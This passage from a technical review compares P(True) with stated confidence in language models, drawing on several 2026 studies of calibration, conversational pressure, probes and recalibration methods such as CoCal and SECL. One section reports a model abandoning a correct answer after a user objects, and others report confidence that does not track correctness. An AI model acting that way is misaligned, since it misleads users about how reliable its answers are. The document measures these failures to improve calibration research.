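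The RMSCE in the row from Matta and colleagues is a root-mean-square version of the ECE. It squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so it is never lower than the ECE for the same bins. In the two rows from Meyer and colleagues, P(True) is also a number the model writes, so both rows compare one stated confidence with another.

### Better calibration, worse ranking

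Voss concludes that neither score works for questions about tables, and that P(True) fails consistently. On WikiTableQuestions, the AUROC of P(True) was between 0.51 and 0.61 for the three models tested. For Gemini it was near chance, at 0.507, while stated confidence reached 0.812.

The same data favor P(True) on calibration. It had the lower ECE in seven of the eight comparisons, but the lower AUROC in six of them. On WikiTableQuestions, GPT-4o-mini and Llama stated average confidences of 0.955 and 0.985, but only about two-thirds of their answers were right. Their mean P(True) was about 0.6. P(True)'s lower values reduced the overconfidence but didn't separate right answers from wrong ones much better.

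The gaps in AUROC between P(True) and stated confidence were largest for Gemini. In the six comparisons with other models, the two AUROCs differed by 0.045 to 0.073, and P(True) had the higher one in two. Gemini's stated confidence was also unusually good. On WikiTableQuestions, the other four models' stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.522 and 0.664.

It is unclear whether these P(True) figures come from token probabilities. Voss describes a second turn that asks "Is your answer correct?" and uses the model's "self-assessed probability". The paper includes the prompt for stated confidence but not the one for P(True), and gives no formula for reading the labels. It also calls all five of its methods black-box, which usually means they need only a model's text. If the models wrote out their probabilities, the study compared two kinds of stated confidence.

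Gemini's mean P(True) on WikiTableQuestions was 0.511, although 74.5% of its answers were right. If half of the scores had been 0 and half 1, with no relation to correctness, the ECE would have been about 0.49. The actual ECE was 0.240, almost the same as the 0.234 gap between accuracy and mean confidence. Gemini's scores must therefore have been mostly near the middle of the range. Such scores could come from an uncertain model or from a program that fills in 0.5 when it can't find a probability.

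On WikiTableQuestions, the two scores also applied to partly different answers. Gemini was right 65.5% of the time when it had to state a confidence with its answer and 74.5% of the time in the P(True) runs. This difference can't be the main cause of P(True)'s low AUROC, because on TableBench Gemini's accuracy was the same in both settings and its P(True) AUROC was even lower, at 0.423.

Voss presented each table in four file formats and counted how often a model gave the same answer. This agreement nearly always ranked answers better than P(True) or stated confidence did. For Llama on WikiTableQuestions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.737, against 0.568 for P(True) and 0.523 for stated confidence. The one exception was Gemini on the same questions, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.812 and agreement had 0.776. Combining P(True) with agreement raised the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.013 over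 agreement alone in the three models tested, so P(True) added a little information.

### Reasoning reverses the result

Yang and colleagues compare calibration more cleanly, because they compute both scores for the same answers. They show the model the question and its own full response. For stated confidence, they ask for a number from 0 to 100. For P(True), they ask for A (true) or B (false), and the score is the raw probability of A.

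The researchers report results for 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting, including GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight reasoning models from OpenAI, at low and high reasoning effort. The five sets of questions were TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro, FreshQA (factual questions), GPQA Diamond (expert-level multiple-choice questions) and the reasoning part of LiveBench. The next table shows how often each score had the lower ECE.

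| Models | P(True) lower | Equal | Stated confidence lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 with thinking off | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3 with thinking on | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS | 2 | 0 | 18 |

In both ties, the Brier scores are identical as well, which suggests a copying error in the published tables.

The two Qwen3 models are the most informative because thinking can be turned on or off without changing their weights. P(True) had the lower ECE in all ten comparisons with thinking off, but in only one with thinking on. Differences in preference tuning can't explain this reversal, although they may explain differences between companies' models.

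Higher accuracy could explain part of it. Reasoning usually makes more answers right, and this helps a score that is always high. Suppose that stated confidence is always 1. Suppose also that P(True) is always 0 or 1, and gives 1 to 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the accuracy is a, then

ECE of stated confidence = 1 − a

ECE of P(True) = 0.05a + 0.5(1 − a).

| Accuracy | ECE: stated | ECE: P(True) | AUROC: stated | AUROC: P(True) |
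|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0725 | 0.5 | 0.725 |

Above an accuracy of about 91%, the uninformative score has the lower ECE, because P(True) adds more error by rejecting a few of the many right answers than it removes by catching half of the few wrong ones.

But accuracy alone doesn't explain which method has the lower ECE. On TriviaQA, GPT-OSS-20B at low effort answered only 52.0% of questions correctly, and its P(True) still had a higher ECE than its stated confidence, about 0.25 against 0.22. Llama 3.1 70B answered 79.1% correctly, and its P(True) had the lower ECE, 0.156 against 0.189.

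Saturated scores are a better explanation for the GPT-OSS results. In all 20 GPT-OSS comparisons, the Brier score of P(True) was within 0.003 of the ECE. As with ChatGPT in 2023, this means that nearly every score was 0 or 1 and the ECE is roughly the share of wrong verdicts. For GPT-OSS-120B at high effort on MMLU-Pro, that share was about 22%, but only 11.8% of its answers were wrong, so calling every answer true would have produced fewer wrong verdicts. At least 10% of all its answers must have been right but received a P(True) near 0.

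Such rejections could be real misjudgments, or Yang and colleagues may have read the probability of the letter before the model finished reasoning. They do not say where in these models' output they read it. Because they did not normalise the probability of A against that of B, reading it at the wrong position would push P(True) towards 0.

Matta and colleagues did specify the position. They read the first token of a reasoning model's reply and dropped replies in which neither label was among the most probable tokens. In their main experiment, P(True) came out slightly ahead of stated confidence on both measures, but neither was much use. Both scores were nearly always extreme, and their AUROCs were below 0.6. On the same questions, the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed separated right from wrong answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.825. P(True)'s small lead here is weak evidence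 that it is more reliable, because first-token readings worked so badly for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode.

Yang and colleagues plotted both scores for questions that two models both got right and questions that both got wrong, but did not report AUROCs. Stated confidence appeared to separate these groups least. P(True) was somewhat better, though it was also high for many of the questions both models got wrong.

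Rankings of models by ECE are about equally unstable with either score. When researchers matched the accuracy of two models in three different ways, the model with the lower ECE stayed ahead under all three in only 30% of comparisons for P(True) and 27.5% for stated confidence.

### The same answer in a different context

A token's probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much this affects comparisons with stated confidence. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the context in which they measured the probability of the answer's tokens.

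As an invented example, suppose a model answers "Thomas Jefferson" and states a confidence of 90%. The answer's tokens might have a probability of 0.57 after a prompt that contains only the question, and 0.80 after a prompt that also asks for a short answer. The difference between the stated confidence and the token probability would shrink from 0.33 to 0.10, even though the model's answer and stated confidence stayed the same.

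In the experiment on five open models and four sets of questions, the effect was about as large as the difference such comparisons try to measure.

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between stated and token confidence | 0.304 | 0.145 |
| Shift in this gap when the context changes | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Settings, out of 20, where the 95% interval of the shift excludes zero | 19 | 17 |
| Settings, out of 20, where the better score changes | 8 | 8 |

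The last row counts only changes that the statistical intervals support. Most of the shift came from changing the instruction, and less came from moving the answer. The shift also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Stated confidence also depended on how a supplied answer was written.

The token score in this experiment was the answer likelihood, so the figures do not apply directly to P(True). But P(True) is also a token probability that depends on the prompt. As earlier sections described, it changed with the language of the instruction and with which speaker the prompt attributed the answer to. A comparison that uses only one prompt for each score may therefore partly measure the difference between the prompts.

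The contexts do differ between the 2026 studies, and in three of the four below they also differ between the two scores.

| Study | When the model states its confidence | When it judges the answer for P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Voss | In the same reply as the answer, before a brief explanation | In a later turn |
| Matta and colleagues | In a follow-up within the same conversation | In a new prompt with the question and answer |
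| Yang and colleagues | After seeing the question and its full response | After seeing the question and its full response |
| Meyer and colleagues | In the same reply as the answer | In reply to a second prompt |

A model that sees its full response can check the reasoning for mistakes, but a persuasive argument might also make it more confident in a wrong answer. Both prompts in the experiments by Yang and colleagues included the response, so access to it can't explain why one score beat the other. It could have affected the results of the other three studies. Testing both scores with and without the response would separate the effect of seeing it from the effect of the score, but none of these studies did that.

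Both of the scores that Meyer and colleagues compared are written numbers, so their results give a rough idea of the effect of timing. For DeepSeek Flash, asking afterwards lowered the AUROC from 0.956 to 0.920. It also made the model underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.776 at an accuracy of 0.909. For Claude Sonnet 5, asking afterwards raised the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.959. Each model made fewer than ten errors, so these differences could be due to chance. Still, changing the prompt might produce gaps nearly as large as most of those Voss found between P(True) and stated confidence.

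### When the user replies

In a conversation, a good confidence score should change in response to evidence but not to empty repetition. *Not One Belief* tests this with Qwen2.5-7B by adding a second turn to 200 TriviaQA questions. The researcher computed P(True) as the probability of A (true), normalised over A and B (false). The table shows the average change in each score after the user's message.

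| User's message | Stated confidence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.007 |
| Agrees with the answer | −0.10 | +0.002 |
| Objects and suggests a wrong answer | −0.17 | −0.258 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | −0.003 |

Stated confidence fell even when the user agreed. The small average for P(True) in the last row combines increases and decreases. P(True) rose by 0.148 when the model replaced a wrong answer with the right one. It fell by 0.411 when the grading program marked the answer as changing from right to wrong, though most of these cases were probably grading errors.

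P(True) changed most when a user talked the model out of a right answer, falling by 0.845 on average. The model switched to the wrong answer but gave it a very low probability of being true, so a program that checked P(True) could have caught many of these errors. The program could not have caught errors by repeating the question, because P(True) rose by only 0.012 on wrong answers that the model kept.

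P(True) also ranked answers much better than stated confidence did, as these results from before and after the user suggested a wrong answer show.

| | ECE: before | ECE: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.375 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| Answer likelihood | 0.230 | 0.411 | 0.852 | 0.630 |

Stated confidence had a lower ECE after the objection, but the model was still far too cautious. Its mean stated confidence was 0.28 when 59% of its answers were right, and 0.10 when 44% were. The answer likelihood was as reliable as P(True) at first, but became much less reliable as the model repeated wrong answers fluently.

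In a later check on four other models, P(True) again changed by no more than 0.03 when the user repeated the question. Stated confidence fell less consistently across these models, and Phi-4's rose after all four kinds of message. The evidence that P(True) is stable under repetition is therefore stronger than the evidence for its large lead in AUROC, which comes from one model and 195 questions.

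### Do the two scores use the same internal signal?

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from a hidden state whether an answer is right. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers, and its weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers can use a similar probe to look for the direction that corresponds to a high stated confidence.

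*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises evidence that models' stated confidence doesn't reflect all the information they have. Chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. On the same questions, linear probes had AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8, while stated confidence was close to chance.

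Miao and Ungar offered a possible reason in 2026. As *Not One Belief* describes their work, the direction that predicts accuracy and the direction behind stated confidence are nearly at right angles. If v is the accuracy direction and h the hidden state, the probe reads v·h. Moving the hidden state a distance t along the stated-confidence direction u changes that reading by

v·(h + tu) − v·h = t(v·u),

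which is zero when the directions are at right angles. A model could therefore raise its stated confidence without any change in its internal signal of accuracy. Miao and Ungar brought the two closer together by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also mentions 2026 work that identified specific circuits, or groups of connected components, that inflate stated confidence on wrong answers.

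Kumaran's experiments, also described in *Not One Belief*, suggest that stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. Models first answered and stated their confidence, then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, whereas calibrated token log-probabilities tracked correctness. In Gemma models, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

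Neither study settles where P(True) comes from. Miao and Ungar did not measure P(True), and Kumaran's comparison was with token log-probabilities. P(True) might use the accuracy signal that stated confidence misses, or it might share some of its distortions, since both require the model to assess an answer when prompted.

Among these works, only *Not One Belief* directly compares P(True) with a probe. The probe was trained to predict correctness from hidden states after the first answer, then kept fixed. On Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to questions not used to train the probe, the probe had an AUROC of 0.848, P(True) had 0.852, and stated confidence had only 0.564. The similar results for the probe and P(True) are consistent with a shared signal, but two scores can rank answers equally well for different reasons.

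The probe and P(True) behaved differently in the second turn, which suggests they don't rely on a single shared signal. After the user suggested a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.649, while P(True)'s stayed at 0.862. When the user only repeated the question and the model kept a wrong answer, the probe's estimate rose by 0.32 on unseen questions, but P(True) hardly changed. The probe's estimate seemed to follow whichever answer the model kept. This pattern was clear in Qwen2.5-7B and had some support in Llama-3-8B, but did not hold in four other models.

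These comparisons are correlational. A causal test would steer a model along its stated-confidence direction and check whether P(True) changes as well.

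## Can a distorted P(True) be corrected?

Adding few-shot examples, showing the model rival answers, and presenting its answer as the user's can all improve P(True), but each changes the prompts. A developer can instead correct the score afterwards, train the model to judge better, or use P(True) to train the model's stated confidence.

### Recalibrating the score

The usual correction applies a straight line to the log-odds:

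log(P′ / (1 − P′)) = a × log(P / (1 − P)) + b,

where P is the original P(True) and P′ the corrected one. An a below 1 undoes exaggeration, and a negative b removes a general lean towards "True". Temperature scaling is the case where b = 0 and a = 1/T. Platt scaling fits both constants. In either case, a program needs answers already marked right or wrong. It picks the constants that maximise the average of log P′ over the right answers and log(1 − P′) over the wrong ones.

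| Original P(True) | Log-odds | With T = 2.5 | With T = 2.5 and b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | −3.89 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Temperature scaling can move a score towards 0.5 but never past it. If answers with a P(True) of 0.60 are right only 30% of the time, the correction also needs an added constant, b.

As long as a is positive, the answers stay in the same order, so the AUROC can't change.

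The formula also has no effect on a score of exactly 1, whose log-odds are infinite. This is probably why temperature scaling barely changed ChatGPT's P(True) in the tests by Tian and colleagues, although the same method lowered the ECE of stated confidence on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084. A program that estimates P(True) by counting replies could add one imaginary "True" and one imaginary "False" to the count. Ten "True" replies out of ten would then become 11/12, or about 0.92, which the formula can adjust, but answers that tied at ten out of ten would still be tied.

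Temperature scaling also works poorly on scores just below 1. A P(True) of 0.9999999 has log-odds of about 16, and a temperature of 2.5 lowers it only to 0.998. A temperature of 20 would lower it to 0.69 but would also lower 0.90 to 0.53.

Constants fitted on one task may fail on another. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 2-2B answered 18.6% of GSM8K questions and 73.8% of ARC questions correctly. If right answers have the same spread of scores on both sets, and wrong answers do too, the ideal b is higher on ARC by the difference in the log-odds of the two accuracies, about 2.5. With the b from GSM8K, an ARC answer with an 80% chance of being correct would get a corrected P(True) of 0.24.

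Recalibration works well when the fitting data match the test data. Hedna and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a P(True) normalised over rival answers, using 500 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA. They fitted the temperature on 1,600 of the 2,000 questions, tested it on the other 400, and repeated this until they had tested every question. The last column shows the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

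| Model | T | ECE: before | ECE: after | Brier: before | Brier: after | Brier: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.8 | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.223 | 0.218 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.7 | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.211 | 0.208 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.0 | 0.141 | 0.037 | 0.259 | 0.233 | 0.250 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 2.4 | 0.154 | 0.059 | 0.227 | 0.205 | 0.222 |

After the correction, all four models beat the constant, including Gemma and Phi, which had done worse than it before. The AUROCs fell by up to 0.011, probably because each of the five rounds had its own T, which can change the order of answers from different rounds. The fitting data always included questions from all four sets, so these results provide little evidence about how well the correction works on new tasks.

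### Training the judgment on marked answers

To improve the ranking, a developer has to change how the model judges its answers. Lin and colleagues did this by training GPT-3 in 2022, and supervised tuning after reinforcement learning has since worked well on a newer model. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) examines how many graded answers such training needs and what a model learns from them.

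The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat versions of all three. A harder test removed the options from MMLU questions, so the models had to write their own answers. On these open-ended questions, the untrained P(True) was poorly calibrated, and more accurate models did not have a lower expected calibration error (ECE).

Kapoor and colleagues then compared three ways of training on about 20,000 marked answers. The first trained a small network that reads the model's hidden states and leaves the model unchanged. The second combined such a network with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to the model while keeping its original weights fixed. The third used LoRA with a written question about correctness, to which the model replies "i" for no or "ii" for yes. This third version, a trained P(True), gave the best results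 on open-ended questions. The network without LoRA beat the untrained scores on multiple-choice questions, but open-ended questions required changing the model.

Training on 1,000 labelled answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000, and the gains were small beyond about 5,000. Calibration also depended on how the model was trained. Averaged over six models, the ECE was 0.299 after training on the labels alone and 0.108 when the training also penalised predictions that moved far from the original model's. The AUROC hardly differed, at 0.702 and 0.716.

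A trained model might learn only which kinds of question tend to get wrong answers. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the original labels, so that only the questions carried useful information. This model did about as well as the network that reads hidden states, but clearly worse than the model trained on the real answers. The trained P(True) therefore reflects both the difficulty of the question and the answer itself.

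The training also carried over to new question formats, although going from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder than the reverse. The trained Mistral 7B even ranked Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did, so a developer could train an open model to judge answers from a closed one that returns no token probabilities.

In a small study, 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with the help of Mistral 7B's answers and a confidence score for each. They agreed with the model more often when the trained score was high, and ignored random scores. The scores helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy.

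### A separate network trained alongside the model

Marking answers takes time, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already produces marked answers. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reuses these answers in a method called CoCal (Companion Confidence Calibration).

CoCal trains a small separate network to predict whether an answer is right from the model's hidden state at the answer's last token and the average hidden state over all the answer's tokens. The training minimises the Brier score and cannot affect the model's answers, because the network has its own parameters. Two earlier methods trained the model itself to solve problems and state its confidence at the same time, and their accuracy was 9.9 and 5.0 percentage points lower than CoCal's.

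The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems for Qwen3-8B after 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The model was right 63.8% of the time. The network in the third row has the same design as CoCal's, but the researchers trained it on answers they sampled after the reinforcement learning ended.

| Score | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), normalised | 0.980 | 0.343 | 0.859 |
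| Agreement among ten answers | 0.736 | 0.129 | 0.904 |
| Network trained afterwards | 0.711 | 0.120 | 0.872 |
| CoCal | 0.644 | 0.096 | 0.896 |

P(True) ranked the answers well but was close to 1 almost everywhere. Its mean exceeded the accuracy by 0.342, which accounts for nearly all of its ECE. Recalibration might remove much of this error, though one pair of constants might not fit all five sets, because accuracy ranged from 34.7% to 86.0% while the mean P(True) stayed between 0.960 and 0.991. Ni and colleagues compared CoCal only with the uncorrected score, so AUROC is the fairer measure of what CoCal adds to P(True). CoCal's AUROC was 0.037 higher.

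CoCal's advantage over the later network may come from training on more mistakes, since the model made more of them early in its own training. The later network also needed more than 14 hours of extra sampling on one GPU, while training CoCal took about 15 seconds.

Ni and colleagues then used the networks, trained only on mathematics, to score answers to factual questions. P(True) had an ECE of 0.531 and an AUROC of 0.694. CoCal reached an AUROC of 0.726, and a variant with more graded training targets had an ECE of 0.104. The network trained afterwards had an AUROC of 0.667, so it ranked factual answers worse than the untrained P(True).

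CoCal replaces P(True) with a different score but doesn't change the model's own verdicts or stated confidence. It also requires access to hidden states, so only a closed model's developers can use it on that model.

### Using P(True) as a teacher

Hedna and colleagues use P(True) itself as the training target, in a method called SECL (Self-Calibrating Language Models). SECL trains the confidence that a model states while the model is in use, without checking whether its answers are right. It works as follows:

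1. The model answers a question and states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, where each digit covers ten percentage points. The program averages the midpoints of these ranges, weighted by the digits' probabilities. If "9" has a probability of 0.6 and "8" has 0.4, the stated confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91.
2. The program tracks the entropy of the model's token probabilities from question to question. A sustained rise suggests that a new kind of question has arrived, and it starts a round of training on 50 questions.
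3. During this round, the original model judges the answer and its rivals, which are either the other options or four alternatives that the model writes. If P(True) is 0.9 for the answer and 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for the rivals, the normalised score is 0.9 / 2.0 = 0.45.
4. If the two confidences fall in the same range or in neighbouring ones, the program skips the question. Otherwise it limits the gap to 0.15 and sets a target halfway across it. Here the target is 0.91 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.835.
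5. A LoRA update moves the stated confidence towards the target. It changes about 0.01% to 0.02% as many parameters as the model has, and its effects carry over to later questions.

The full formula for the third step includes a constant τ for each model:

normalised P(True) = P₀^(1/τ) / (P₀^(1/τ) + Σ Pᵢ^(1/τ)),

where P₀ belongs to the answer and the Pᵢ to its rivals. The example uses τ = 1. This version follows the paper's appendix. The main text has exp(P/τ) instead of P^(1/τ), but with four rivals and a τ of 0.7, that score could never exceed 0.51, and the published scores spread over nearly the whole range.

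The teacher has to stay fixed because a model that supplied its own targets while changing could drift without limit, as Hedna (2026) explains in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, a master's thesis with the same title as the paper.

The table compares the stated confidence before training, the teacher, and the stated confidence after training on the same 2,000 questions.

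| Model | ECE: before | ECE: teacher | ECE: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: teacher | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.521 |

SECL reduced the ECE by 56% to 78%, trained on 6% to 26% of the questions, and changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also required less computation than calculating the normalised P(True) for every question. But its AUROC was lower than the teacher's in all four models, and in three it was lower than before training.

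The loss was greatest on TruthfulQA. The teacher's AUROC there was between 0.729 and 0.818 for the three smaller models, but SECL's was between 0.343 and 0.454. After training, these models tended to state higher confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

### How can a student be better calibrated than its teacher?

Hedna's thesis presents SECL's lower ECE as proof that the student surpasses its teacher, yet it also says that SECL's calibration "can never exceed that of its signal". A student that copied every score would have the same ECE as its teacher. It can get a lower ECE only if its scores differ from the teacher's, and losing information is one way they can differ.

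Suppose the teacher gives half of the answers 0.9, of which 70% are right, and the other half 0.3, of which 50% are right. The teacher's ECE is 0.2 and its AUROC is about 0.60. A student that can't distinguish the two halves minimises its squared error by giving every answer the teacher's average, 0.6. Overall accuracy is also 60%, so the student's ECE is 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5. SECL's results show the same combination of better calibration and worse ranking.

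Errors on different tasks can also cancel out. After training, Gemma was far too confident on GSM8K, where it got 18% of questions right and had an ECE of 0.356. Its ECE over all four sets together was 0.056, so it must have been underconfident elsewhere. Averaging the ECEs of the four sets prevents this. Hedna and colleagues don't give the teacher's separate results for Llama 3.1-8B.

| Model | Before | Teacher | After |
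|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.198 | 0.108 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | – | 0.106 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.191 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.252 | 0.177 | 0.174 |

By this measure, SECL reduced ECE by about 30% to 60%. Its lead over the teacher almost disappeared for Phi and shrank for Gemma, but grew slightly for Llama 3.2-3B.

SECL's Brier scores were less favorable, at 0.254 for Gemma and 0.251 for Phi. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have scored better, at 0.250 and 0.223. The temperature-scaled teacher had a better Brier score and AUROC than SECL for all four models, and a lower ECE for three.

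Hedna and colleagues object that recalibration with labels achieves its low ECE by squeezing the scores together. With a fitted temperature of 17.6, Llama 3.2-3B's stated confidence scores all fell between 0.44 and 0.56. But those scores had an AUROC of 0.510, barely above chance, so they contained almost no information to preserve. The same model's P(True) still ranged from 0.14 to 0.86 after recalibration.

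SECL also relies on some labels. For each model, the researchers used the τ that gave the teacher its lowest ECE, and computing ECE requires knowing which answers are right. Changing τ from 3.0 to 0.3 raised the teacher's ECE for Llama 3.1-8B from 0.120 to 0.270.

SECL did better when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions with open-ended ones. For Llama 3.2-3B, the ECE over the whole stream of questions fell from 0.195 to 0.047, and the AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.618, close to the teacher's 0.625.

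### When the teacher is wrong

If a wrong answer has a high normalised P(True), SECL trains the model to state more confidence in it, and the procedure cannot detect the mistake.

On Llama 3.2-3B, Hedna and colleagues tested a different teacher, the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. With this teacher, the ECE of the stated confidence rose from 0.170 to 0.432, and its AUROC fell to 0.443. They attribute this to the teacher being overconfident, but that can't be the whole explanation. The stated confidence can't exceed 0.95 and 56.4% of the answers were right, so a model that was overconfident throughout would have an ECE of at most 0.386. The model must therefore also have stated too little confidence in some answers.

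The agreement score had an ECE of 0.093, well below the 0.170 of the confidence it was meant to improve. Training on a well-calibrated score is therefore not guaranteed to work.

This weakens Hedna's proposed check of using SECL only on models whose normalised P(True) has a lower ECE than their stated confidence. Qwen 2.5-3B fails the check, with a best ECE of 0.257 for P(True) and 0.247 for stated confidence. Hedna and colleagues call this model a negative control and say that SECL correctly produces no improvement on it. But their published results for Qwen include only the two scores before training, so they don't show how SECL would affect it.

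Even with a suitable teacher, the outcome depends on which questions arrive and when. With the four sets in reverse order, SECL lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1-8B by only 16% and worsened its Brier score. On a stream twice as long (4,000 questions), Llama 3.2-3B and Gemma still improved, but Phi's ECE was worse with SECL (0.259) than without it (0.192). Phi's AUROC was better with SECL (0.712 versus 0.593), the reverse of what happened on the shorter stream.
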